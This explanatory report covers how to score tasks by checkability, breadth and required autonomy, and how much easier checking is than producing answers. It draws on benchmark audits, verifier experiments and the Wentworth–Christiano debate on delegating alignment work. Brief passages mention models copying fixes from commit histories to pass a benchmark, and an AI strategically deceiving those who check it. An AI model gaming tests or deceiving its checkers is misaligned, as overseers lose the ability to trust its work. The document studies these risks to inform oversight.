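# Measuring how checkable, how broad and how autonomous a task is

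## What does it mean to score a task on these three properties?

Scoring a task means assigning it numbers that describe what the work involves, regardless of who or what does it. Three such numbers bear on the safety of advanced AI. Checkability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably a person, program or model can judge whether an answer is right. Breadth is the number and variety of knowledge domains that a solution draws on. Required autonomy is the minimum independent action needed to do the task to standard. Adding up a column of figures is easy to check, draws on one field and needs almost no independent action. Planning a country's response to a new epidemic draws on medicine, logistics, law and politics, requires hundreds of decisions that nobody can specify in advance, and may take years to judge.

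People are interested in these scores because of a family of proposals for safer AI. Under these proposals, developers would not build the most dangerous kind of system, and would use systems that are narrow, or that act little on their own, for strategically important work. Such work includes defending computer networks and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The plan succeeds only if these limited systems can do the important work.

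### From systems to tasks

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for limited systems. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the intersection of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system can have one or two of these without the rest. For instance, it may be highly capable but narrow, or general but in need of constant oversight. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm from systems that combine all three at a high level, and would offer developers of more limited systems a safe harbour. He calls the limited systems Tool AI and expects them to deliver much of what people want from AGI in medicine, science and national defence. His argument depends on separating the three properties, but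 they may be hard to separate, because a very general and very capable system may need only a little extra software to become autonomous.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cut more finely. Their subject is AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending a message. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its environment, and the grade rises as that environment moves from a simulation, through one where humans carry out the agent's suggestions, to the physical world. Goal complexity runs from a single aim pursued directly up to open-ended aims that the agent must interpret and break down for itself. Their four worked examples, all of them old systems by now, came out like this:

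| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car beats both chatbots on autonomy and trails them on generality, so at least among these four the properties do separate.

All of these grades describe systems, but someone who plans to rely on Tool AI has to ask what each job needs. Generality then becomes breadth, since a system that knows one field may be enough for a job that draws only on that field. Autonomy becomes required autonomy. Intelligence corresponds to difficulty, but knowing that a job is hard does not help anyone decide whether to trust the result. Checkability is more useful for that decision, because where checking an answer is much easier than producing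 one (a difference known as the generator–verifier gap), people can use a system they do not trust and check its answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a related point, arguing that verification gets harder as an agent's goals grow more complex.

### The four parts of a task

A task consists of a goal, its starting materials, its permitted actions and a standard of success. Researchers have used similar definitions for years. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) specifies a problem by its initial state, goal states and failure states. A solution is a sequence of actions that passes through all of the goal states and none of the failure states. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) adds the set of actions available in each state.

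Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, make the parts concrete. *OmniStepBench* (2026) writes each task as

$$\tau = (p,\ W^0,\ T,\ C,\ G,\ t^{\max})$$

where $p$ is the instruction, $W^0$ the starting workspace, $T$ the set of tools, $C$ a list of required output files with a yes-or-no validity check for each, $G$ the scorer and $t^{\max}$ the time limit. The instruction is the goal and the workspace holds the materials. Tools and time limit bound the permitted actions, and $C$ and $G$ together make up the standard of success. To see whether an agent has delivered everything in $C$, the benchmark multiplies the results of the checks, each of them 0 or 1, so one missing file brings the product to zero.

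METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, used a simpler version when it collected tasks from outside contributors. METR's *Specification* suggests writing down the prompt, the available resources, the steps, the time and cost for a human to do the work, and whether scoring is manual or automatic. If scoring is manual, contributors should also say how long the scoring would take, which is a crude measure of checkability.

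### One bug, several tasks

Small changes to any of the four parts can change the scores a lot, as the task of fixing a software bug shows. The benchmark SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports that developers had already resolved in twelve open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and returns a change to the code. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and pass only once the bug is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. In this form the task is highly checkable, since a program can test the change without anyone having to read it. The task is usually narrow, and it requires little autonomy because a developer could reach the same fix with a model that only suggests edits.

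Now suppose the standard is approval by the project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to the code, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, some for poor code quality and some because the fix did not work or broke other code. This result is not an upper limit on what AI can do, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise after feedback, and the newest model dates from 2025. But it shows that "make the tests pass" and "write a fix the project will accept" are different tasks, and checking the second takes an expert's time.

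The goal matters as much. One SWE-bench task comes from a change that repaired three separate faults in a single function of a mathematics library. The bug report given to the model describes only one fault, but the tests cover all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described and then failed. Rewriting the goal to list all three would make the task fair and longer, but no less checkable. A vaguer goal, such as "make this library easier to maintain", would change the scores more. No test settles whether someone has met it, and whoever takes it on must decide what to change and when to stop, which may require knowing something about how other people use the library.

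The materials supplied with a task can change what it requires. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of every past change. A model that can find the fix in the log only has to look it up instead of diagnosing the bug.

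Permitting an action can make a task require less autonomy or make it riskier. An agent that may ask a maintainer what an unclear report means has less to settle alone, so the task requires less autonomy. But if the agent may install the fix on a live website, a check after installation comes too late to protect the site's users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated the risk of nearly a million real agent actions from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, among the riskier groups of actions in a sample where most scored low.

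### What belongs to the task and what does not

In the same audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. This memorization makes those tasks easy for the model, but it doesn't make them narrower or more checkable, because it is a property of the model rather than the task. A commit history in the folder, by contrast, is part of the task, since anyone who attempts it gets the same folder.

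"System" covers more than the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* stresses that an agent's behaviour also depends on its harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its actions), its tools and its environment. Some measures score only the system. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, scores the orchestration code that runs an agent, without giving the agent a task. Such a score may be useful to a regulator, but it doesn't measure how much autonomy a given job needs.

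Users can deploy the same system on the same task with different amounts of granted autonomy, meaning the independence they in fact give it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do and where it operates. The essay keeps the agent and the request fixed, using the example of research on the use of generative AI in the United States, and varies the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries and writes summaries on request. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work and asks the user for preferences and feedback.

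If an agent finished a job to standard with a certain degree of freedom, the job required no more freedom than that, and may have required far less. Anthropic reports that newer users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Growing trust probably explains a good part of the rise, and trust is a property of the users rather than the task. Measures of duration also describe different things. The time a skilled human needs is a property of the task. The length of task that a model completes half the time, called its time horizon, is a property of the system. The number of minutes an agent runs before it stops or someone interrupts it is a property of the deployment.

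A task can become more checkable without changing, because checkability depends on which verifiers exist, and verifiers improve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that flaws in benchmarks are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because models can now inspect prompts, tests and code in greater depth. A checkability score therefore needs a date and a named verifier.

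### What makes a score worth having

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without fixing the distance between ranks. An autonomy grade of 4 is higher than a grade of 2, but it doesn't mean twice as much autonomy, and an average of such grades may mean little. Most breadth and autonomy scores based on human judgement have this limitation.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. The changes METR gave the maintainers to review included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these fixes. They lacked their usual automatic checks, which may explain part of the shortfall, but a review that reverses about a third of the community's own past decisions is a noisy measure. METR adjusted for this by reporting the AI results as a share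 of that 68%.

Validity is the degree to which a score captures what its users want it to capture. A score can be perfectly repeatable without being valid. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently in a 500-task benchmark. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the tests accepted only one implementation or covered features not mentioned in the bug report. These were hard cases, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reviewed all 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. Judgements of validity are not fully reliable either. Human reviewers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

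Benchmark designers sometimes define a valid task more narrowly. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls a task valid if it is correct and a program can check success automatically. This rule is sensible for building a test, but it makes checkability harder to study, because the tasks on which AI has the longest record are the ones that designers picked for being easy to check.

Training also favours checkable tasks. In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The check can be simple. In *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps, the reward is 1 if the app ends up in exactly the target state, such as having the right event in the calendar, and 0 otherwise. *ClawGym II* (2026) also computes its reward from the final state of the agent's workspace. So a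 task with a high checkability score may be both one that people can safely delegate and one that AI will learn early. Correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, can show whether such a link exists, but not what causes it.

For forecasting what AI will be able to do, an attribute of a task has to pass four tests. It must be measurable, preferably before any AI can do the task. It must be interpretable, so that people can judge roughly where an unfamiliar task would fall. Its relation to AI performance must follow a stable trend over time, or nobody can extrapolate from it. And it must be sufficient, or nearly so, which means that it accounts for most of what makes tasks hard:

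$$\text{difficulty} = f(\text{attribute}) + \varepsilon$$

with only a small error $\varepsilon$ left over. Price fails on sufficiency. The benchmark SWE-Lancer records what clients paid for freelance programming jobs, a number that is easy to collect and to understand, and it turned out to track difficulty poorly.

The time a skilled human needs is a better predictor. It is intuitive, and the length of task that models can handle has followed a fairly steady trend, although measuring it gets harder as tasks grow longer and programmers become unwilling to work without AI. But human time alone is probably not enough. Two jobs might each take an expert two hours, even though one has a clear goal and an automatic test and the other has a vague goal and no agreed way to judge the result. If human time were sufficient, models would succeed equally often at both. If they do better at the clear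 one, the forecast needs at least one more attribute, and checkability is the obvious candidate.

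## How much easier is it to check an answer than to produce one?

The case for using systems that people don't trust rests on the generator–verifier gap, but researchers use that name for two quantities. One is the ratio of the time or computing needed to produce an answer to the amount needed to check it. The other is how much the share of right answers rises when a verifier filters out the ones it marks as wrong. A task can have a very high ratio and no gain in accuracy.

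### The cost ratio

A person solving a Sudoku puzzle tries digits, runs into contradictions and backtracks. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the printed clues. By contrast, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about 900 column additions, and fully checking the sum takes about 900 more, so the ratio of solving effort to checking effort is close to 1. Someone could quickly check only the last ten digits, but would miss every error further left. The ratio therefore means little without a statement of how reliable the check is.

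Computer scientists describe the Sudoku pattern with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, there is a fast checking program $V$ such that

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some short } w \text{ gives } V(x, w) = 1$$

"Short" and "fast" mean that the length of $w$ and the running time of $V$ grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of $x$, such as its square or cube. If the question is whether a puzzle has a solution, $w$ is the completed grid. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given $w$. Sudoku on ever larger grids is among the hardest problems in NP. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve all large puzzles quickly, although a computer can still check their solutions quickly.

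NP describes how computing time grows in the worst case, so it doesn't give the ratio of solving time to checking time for any particular puzzle. It is also lopsided, because one completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but proving that a puzzle has none may mean ruling out an enormous number of grids. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study a similar relation for software in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*. In a formal sense, finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies.

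Outside mathematics the ratio varies even more. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of Instagram, whose code took a team of engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. A layperson can't see whether it is secure, so this quick check again covers only part of the standard. Fact-checking an essay, however, can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

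Preparation can raise the ratio. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and good tests do the same for many programming problems. But the preparation itself takes time. A test suite that takes ten hours to write adds 36 seconds per answer if it checks a thousand answers, and ten hours if it checks one.

Wei, who is mainly interested in training, lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse instead of only passed or failed. From these he derives a "verifier's law" that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His main example is AlphaEvolve,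 a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and improves on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, has all five properties.

Wei writes that ease of training is "proportional" to verifiability, but he offers no unit for either, so the law is a rule of thumb. His criteria also don't measure how much easier an answer is to check than to produce. Checking a sum of 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, yet the task does well on the criteria because a computer can check any number of sums almost instantly. The absolute amount of work a check takes is what matters for training. As evidence for the law, Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four criteria and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that popular benchmarks favour easily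 checked tasks, and a test of the law needs tasks that are hard to check too.

### The accuracy gain

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gain formally. A generator $f$ answers questions $x$ drawn from a task, and the true score of an answer $y$ is $u(x, y)$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The generator's average score is

$$J(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[u(x, y)]$$

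A verifier $g$ doesn't know the true scores. It gives each answer its own estimate $\hat u_g(x, y)$, and a rule $w$ turns the estimate into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for answers above some threshold and 0 for the rest, so the verifier just keeps some answers and discards others. Reweighting the generator's answers in this way produces a new distribution, $f[w(\hat u_g)]$, and the gap is the improvement in the average score:

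$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. So Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. If $a_x$ is the average score on question $x$ before filtering, $b_x$ the average after it, and $U_{\max}$ the best possible score, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{b_x - a_x}{U_{\max} - a_x}\right]$$

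Suppose a model gives 100 answers to one question and 40 are right. The verifier keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Accuracy could have risen by at most 60 points, so the relative gap is 20/60, or one third. The verifier also discards 10 right answers, which the gap does not measure, and 20 of the 50 answers it keeps are wrong.

With several questions, the result depends on whether we average the relative gaps or average the accuracies first. If filtering lifts accuracy on one question from 90% to 100% and leaves another at 10%, the relative gaps are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Averaging the accuracies first gives a rise from 50% to 55%, a relative gap of only 0.1.

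The verifier in the example accepts 75% of right answers and a third of wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). If $r$ and $s$ are those two rates and $a$ is the generator's accuracy, the accuracy after filtering is

$$b = \frac{ar}{ar + (1 - a)s}$$

The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but its size depends on the generator too. With $r$ and $s$ held fixed:

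| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 95.3% | 5.3 | 0.53 |

A real verifier's rates vary from one generator to another, so the gain is even less of a fixed property of the task.

### One task, sixteen gaps

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all now old. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. For each question a model wrote 128 answers, and a model then judged each answer once. In one method, the judge labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" became the score. In another, it reasoned in writing and then gave a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

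On GSM8K (school math word problems) and MATH (competition math problems), the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work under nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute when the verifier reasoned before giving a mark. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, which is unsurprising because a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove.

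They then had one model check another's answers. The table shows the gap in percentage points on GSM8K for four Qwen-2 models, with answers labelled "Correct" or "Incorrect". Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Generator | Verifier 0.5B | Verifier 1.5B | Verifier 7B | Verifier 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 8.41 | 13.38 | 24.91 |
| 1.5B | 5.16 | 5.27 | 11.84 | 21.60 |
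| 7B | 4.88 | 5.29 | 4.66 | 11.48 |
| 72B | −4.10 | −1.51 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

Every cell uses the same questions, but the gap ranges from a gain of almost 25 points to a loss of 4. The largest verifier improves the smallest generator's accuracy a great deal and its own only a little. The two smallest verifiers make the largest generator's output worse. GSM8K therefore has no single gap. An accuracy gain depends on the task, the generator and the verifier, so a report of one is incomplete unless it names all three.

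Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tried to separate the causes. They gave 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning to 15 models, sampled 64 answers per model and problem, and had every model verify a selection of the answers from all 15. They measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate. On easier problems, verifiers accepted more of the right answers, but their success at catching wrong ones had no predictable relation to difficulty. Wrong answers were harder to catch when they came from stronger models, whose mistakes look more like good work.

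The verifier's problem-solving skill mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking improved steadily with skill. On easy problems extra skill made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a threshold. When the same verifier filtered both models' answers, a model with 9 billion parameters closed about three quarters of its accuracy gap with a 27-billion-parameter sibling. One concern is that a verifier that did well on last year's generator may do worse on this year's, even on the same task.

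Checking one's own work brings a further difficulty. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models judge individual steps in solutions to hard, open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's, and it was worst at catching errors in its own. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that at least part of the reason was that Gemini's errors were harder to spot, rather than that Gemini favoured its own work.

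### Where the gain vanishes

Sudoku shows that the two meanings of "gap" can differ widely. A solution takes far less work to check than to find, and a very short program could check every grid perfectly. But when Song and colleagues gave models 288 small puzzles on 4-by-4 grids, three of the four Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing from checking their own solutions. The largest solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and filtering its solutions added 17 points, roughly tripling its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the smaller models could not reason well enough to apply even explicit rules for checking, and that their training data included plenty of marked mathematics but few marked Sudokus.

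On 3,610 trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models were right between 6.5% and 41.5% of the time, and checking added less than one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues explained that a model either has met the fact in training or hasn't, so asking it to check adds nothing.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate that explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They distinguish factual gaps from computational ones (as in Sudoku) and aesthetic ones (recognising a great poem without being able to write one). To control exactly what a model had seen, they invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they learned to recall it, and recognition also survived further training on unrelated material better than recall did. But when the researchers changed a fact and trained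 on the new version, the models recalled the new answer while accepting both the new and the old as correct.

Frontier models showed the same pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. These figures slightly overstate the advantage of checking, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces an exact score. Rescaling the 84% so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1 gives 0.68, which is still above 0.50. The gap was widest for facts with moderate coverage in the training data, since the model could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage and could do both for facts with heavy coverage.

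These results don't strictly contradict the earlier result of zero. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had the model filter its own. A model is presumably worse at rejecting a wrong score from its own memory than one that somebody else made up.

### Picking one answer out of many

In practice, a user wants one answer and doesn't care about the average quality of all the answers that pass a filter. A common method is to sample many answers and let a verifier choose one. How well this works depends on the headroom, which is the gap between the accuracy of a single answer and the chance that at least one sample is right.

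Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, measured the headroom on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, so grading requires no judgement. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was right on 54.7% of the problems, but when the model chose among its own answers, it chose a right one on only 41.9%, recovering 36% of the headroom. These figures imply that a single answer was right about 35% of the time, so selection added about 7 points, a positive gap by Song and colleagues' definition, and left about 13 points unrecovered. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

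Jain also reports that the unclaimed part was larger for the stronger generator. This fits a relative gap that grows with scale, because a model can get better at choosing while the number of right answers it might have chosen grows faster. A stronger verifier from the other model family raised the result by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, these differences amount to three problems and two problems, so the direction is suggestive at best, although it matches the table of Qwen-2 models above.

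Some researchers reverse the definition. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the chance that a right answer is among the samples minus the chance that the verifier selects one. A large gap then means that the verifier often fails to select a right answer when there is one, and a perfect verifier brings the gap to zero. A reader who compares the two literatures without noticing the different definitions will draw the opposite conclusion from the same number.

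Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how far many mediocre verifiers together could close the gap. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, and 33 open models judged them. The average results were as follows.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Ask one model to check repeatedly | 66.9% |
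| Average the scores of ten leading verifiers | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weigh 33 verifiers by estimated accuracy (Weaver) | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

Plain averaging barely helped because it counted poor verifiers as much as good ones. Weaver estimates how good each verifier is from how often verifiers agree. Suppose half of all answers are right and verifiers err independently. Two verifiers that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of answers, while two that are right 60% of the time will agree on only 52%. Weaver uses agreement rates across many pairs to give better verifiers more weight. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the data, mainly to estimate how many answers are right overall.

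On these figures, Weaver recovered about 82% of the headroom, while choosing the most common answer recovered 16% with the same generator and questions. The assumption of independent errors is the weak point. Verifiers that make the same mistakes will agree with one another and look accurate, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that extra verifiers added less and less because their errors on hard questions overlapped. Three of the four question sets are also multiple choice. A hundred attempts at such a question may include the right letter by luck, so 91.9% probably overstates how often the attempts included a sound answer.

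Taking the most common answer requires no judge. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treated this vote as the verifier and found a positive gain on three test sets, which a model could use as a training signal. The vote fails when the right answer is in the minority. Voting also did not make selection work in Jain's experiment, where the eight answers tended to differ.

### Is checking easier in general?

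All of these experiments use questions with known answers, which alignment research mostly lacks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the researcher John Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with fellow researcher Paul Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to check. He guesses that Christiano thinks they are, and so expects humanity to delegate much of alignment to AI. Wentworth thinks that people who delegate such work will usually get results that are bad in ways they don't notice.

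Wentworth argues, in part, that the comparison with NP misleads people. By definition, NP contains problems whose answers are easy to check, so we can infer little about problems in general from the fact that checking is easier than solving within NP. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. The writer can choose a program they understand, whereas a verifier has to handle any program it is given. An adversary makes the verifier's task harder by searching for inputs that the verifier gets wrong.

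Christiano replies with the example of a pile of sand. A worker asked for a pile more than six inches tall can easily make one twelve inches tall. If the pile is 6.000001 inches tall, the verifier can either measure it with very precise instruments or ask for a taller one. Similarly, a verifier can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. This changes the task from producing a right answer to producing one that is easy to recognise as right. It works well if enough good answers are easy to recognise, but it is much less clear whether good alignment research is.

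Their argument about software security is more telling. Christiano grants that it is very hard to tell whether a large program contains a security flaw. But a claim to have found one is easy to check, because the claimant can demonstrate the attack. So people could have AI systems look for flaws in other systems' work, and would only need to judge the claims. As with NP problems, there is a short proof that a flaw exists, but there may be no short proof that a program has none. Confirming and repairing many flaws therefore makes a program safer without showing that it is safe. To show that it is safe, the systems searching for flaws must be at least as good at finding them as the producer is at hiding them, and must report what they find.

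Wentworth adds that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where they can't recognise a flaw even after someone points it out, so the lack of famous examples proves little. He cites juries, which are unreliable even though they hear each side explain what is wrong with the other's case. Christiano responds by looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. He examined some entries from contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had shown it to them. This is evidence against Wentworth's view, but it comes from small programs whose readers know that there is a trick.

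Many everyday problems lack even a usable standard of success. Wentworth wants to know which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a test for that, and more computing wouldn't help. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, answers that the claim was only that checking is *easier than producing*, not that it is easy. On his reading, hidden defects in a refrigerator count against the claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Mark Xu, who also defends delegation and thinks Wentworth misdescribes Christiano, objects that some properties being hard to check doesn't mean all the important ones are. Wentworth replies that one hard-to-check property is enough if survival depends on it, and his main candidate is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving the people who check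 it.

Shah and Wentworth can both be right about the same task, because Shah's claim is about how the effort of checking compares with the effort of producing an answer, while Wentworth is worried about the wrong answers that get through. When sorting promising research ideas from poor ones, relatively easy checking and a modest accuracy gain may be enough, since a bad idea wastes some time before people move on. For an irreversible decision, the false acceptance rate matters far more. The verifier in the worked example achieved a gap of 20 points, but two in five of the answers it approved were still wrong.

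None of the experiments tested a verifier against a generator that was trying to deceive it. But selection can produce a mild version of the same pressure without any intent to deceive. In Song and colleagues' knockout tournaments, each round generally added less accuracy than the one before, and later rounds sometimes reduced it. They attribute this to the verifier's mistakes, because the wrong answers that survive to the later rounds are the ones it is most likely to prefer.

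## What does a check cost, and how long does it take?

An answer can be easier to check than to produce and still be impractical to check. Four numbers mostly determine whether a check is practical. The cost per check is the money or labour needed to reach one verdict. Check latency is the time between finishing an answer and knowing whether it was right. The other two are the false acceptance rate, covered in the previous section, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that fail the check. A task can do well on one measure and badly on another. A soil test for a garden may cost a few dollars but take three weeks. A committee of senior engineers can judge a design in an afternoon, but at great expense, and it might reach a different verdict a month later.

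### The price of an accepted answer

Suppose a generator produces answers one at a time until a verifier accepts one. Producing an answer costs $G$ and checking it costs $V$. A share $p$ of the answers is right. The verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$, so its false rejection rate is $1-a$ and its false acceptance rate is $b$.

An answer can pass by being right and getting through, which has probability $pa$, or by being wrong and getting through, which has probability $(1-p)b$. If the rates stay constant, one acceptance takes on average $1/(pa+(1-p)b)$ attempts, and each attempt costs $G+V$. Hence

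$$\text{cost per accepted answer} = \frac{G+V}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

The share of accepted answers that are right is the previous section's accuracy after filtering, with $p$ now standing for the generator's accuracy and $a$ and $b$ for the rates at which right and wrong answers pass:

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If a generator is right 10% of the time and a verifier passes 95% of right answers, then out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 95 of those pass. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, the verifier also passes 45 of the 900 wrong answers, so only 68% of the accepted answers are right. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, it passes nine wrong answers, and 91% of the accepted answers are right.

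| $p$ | $a$ | $b$ | Attempts per accepted answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.1 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 9.6 | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 16.9 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 51.5 | 49% |

The cost per accepted answer that is also right is $(G+V)/(pa)$, or about 10.5 attempts, in both rows. The stricter check in the second row looks more expensive to a buyer who compares prices per accepted answer, even if $V$ is the same for both. That buyer will prefer the laxer check, because accepting more wrong answers lowers the price per accepted answer.

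In the third row, the verifier rejects half of the right answers, which makes each accepted answer much more expensive, but most accepted answers are still right. False rejections mainly waste money, but false acceptances put wrong answers into use. The last row is worrying for hard research problems, where right answers are rare. When one answer in a hundred is right, a verifier that accepts only 1% of the wrong answers still accepts slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

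When the verifier is a person, progress in AI tends to lower $G$ and leave $V$ unchanged. If an answer costs $1 to produce and $100 of an expert's time to check, an accepted answer costs about $721 at the first row's rates. Making the generator free lowers this only to $714. Doubling the generator's success rate to 20% instead lowers it to $439 and raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 83%.

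Combining checks also saves money, because a nearly free program can screen the answers first and leave the expert to read only the 14 in 100 that pass. If the expert has the same error rates as the program and errs independently of it, 98% of the answers that pass both checks are right. If the expert always makes the same mistakes as the program, the second check catches no more wrong answers.

### How many attempts fit into a year

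A generator that is right one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one right answer. If each attempt starts only after the previous one has been checked, the 22 checks take 22 seconds at one second each, about three weeks at one day each, and 22 years at one year each.

These counts leave out the time $t$ it takes to produce an answer. With latency $L$, a year of length $T$ holds $T/(t+L)$ rounds. Once $L$ is much larger than $t$, a faster generator barely increases the number of rounds.

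Running attempts side by side avoids this if only one success is needed. Twenty-two field trials of a crop could all start one spring and finish by that autumn. But they would cost 22 times as much as one, and no trial could be designed using the results of the others. This is a good reason to list speed and the number of checks that can run at once as separate criteria, as *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* does.

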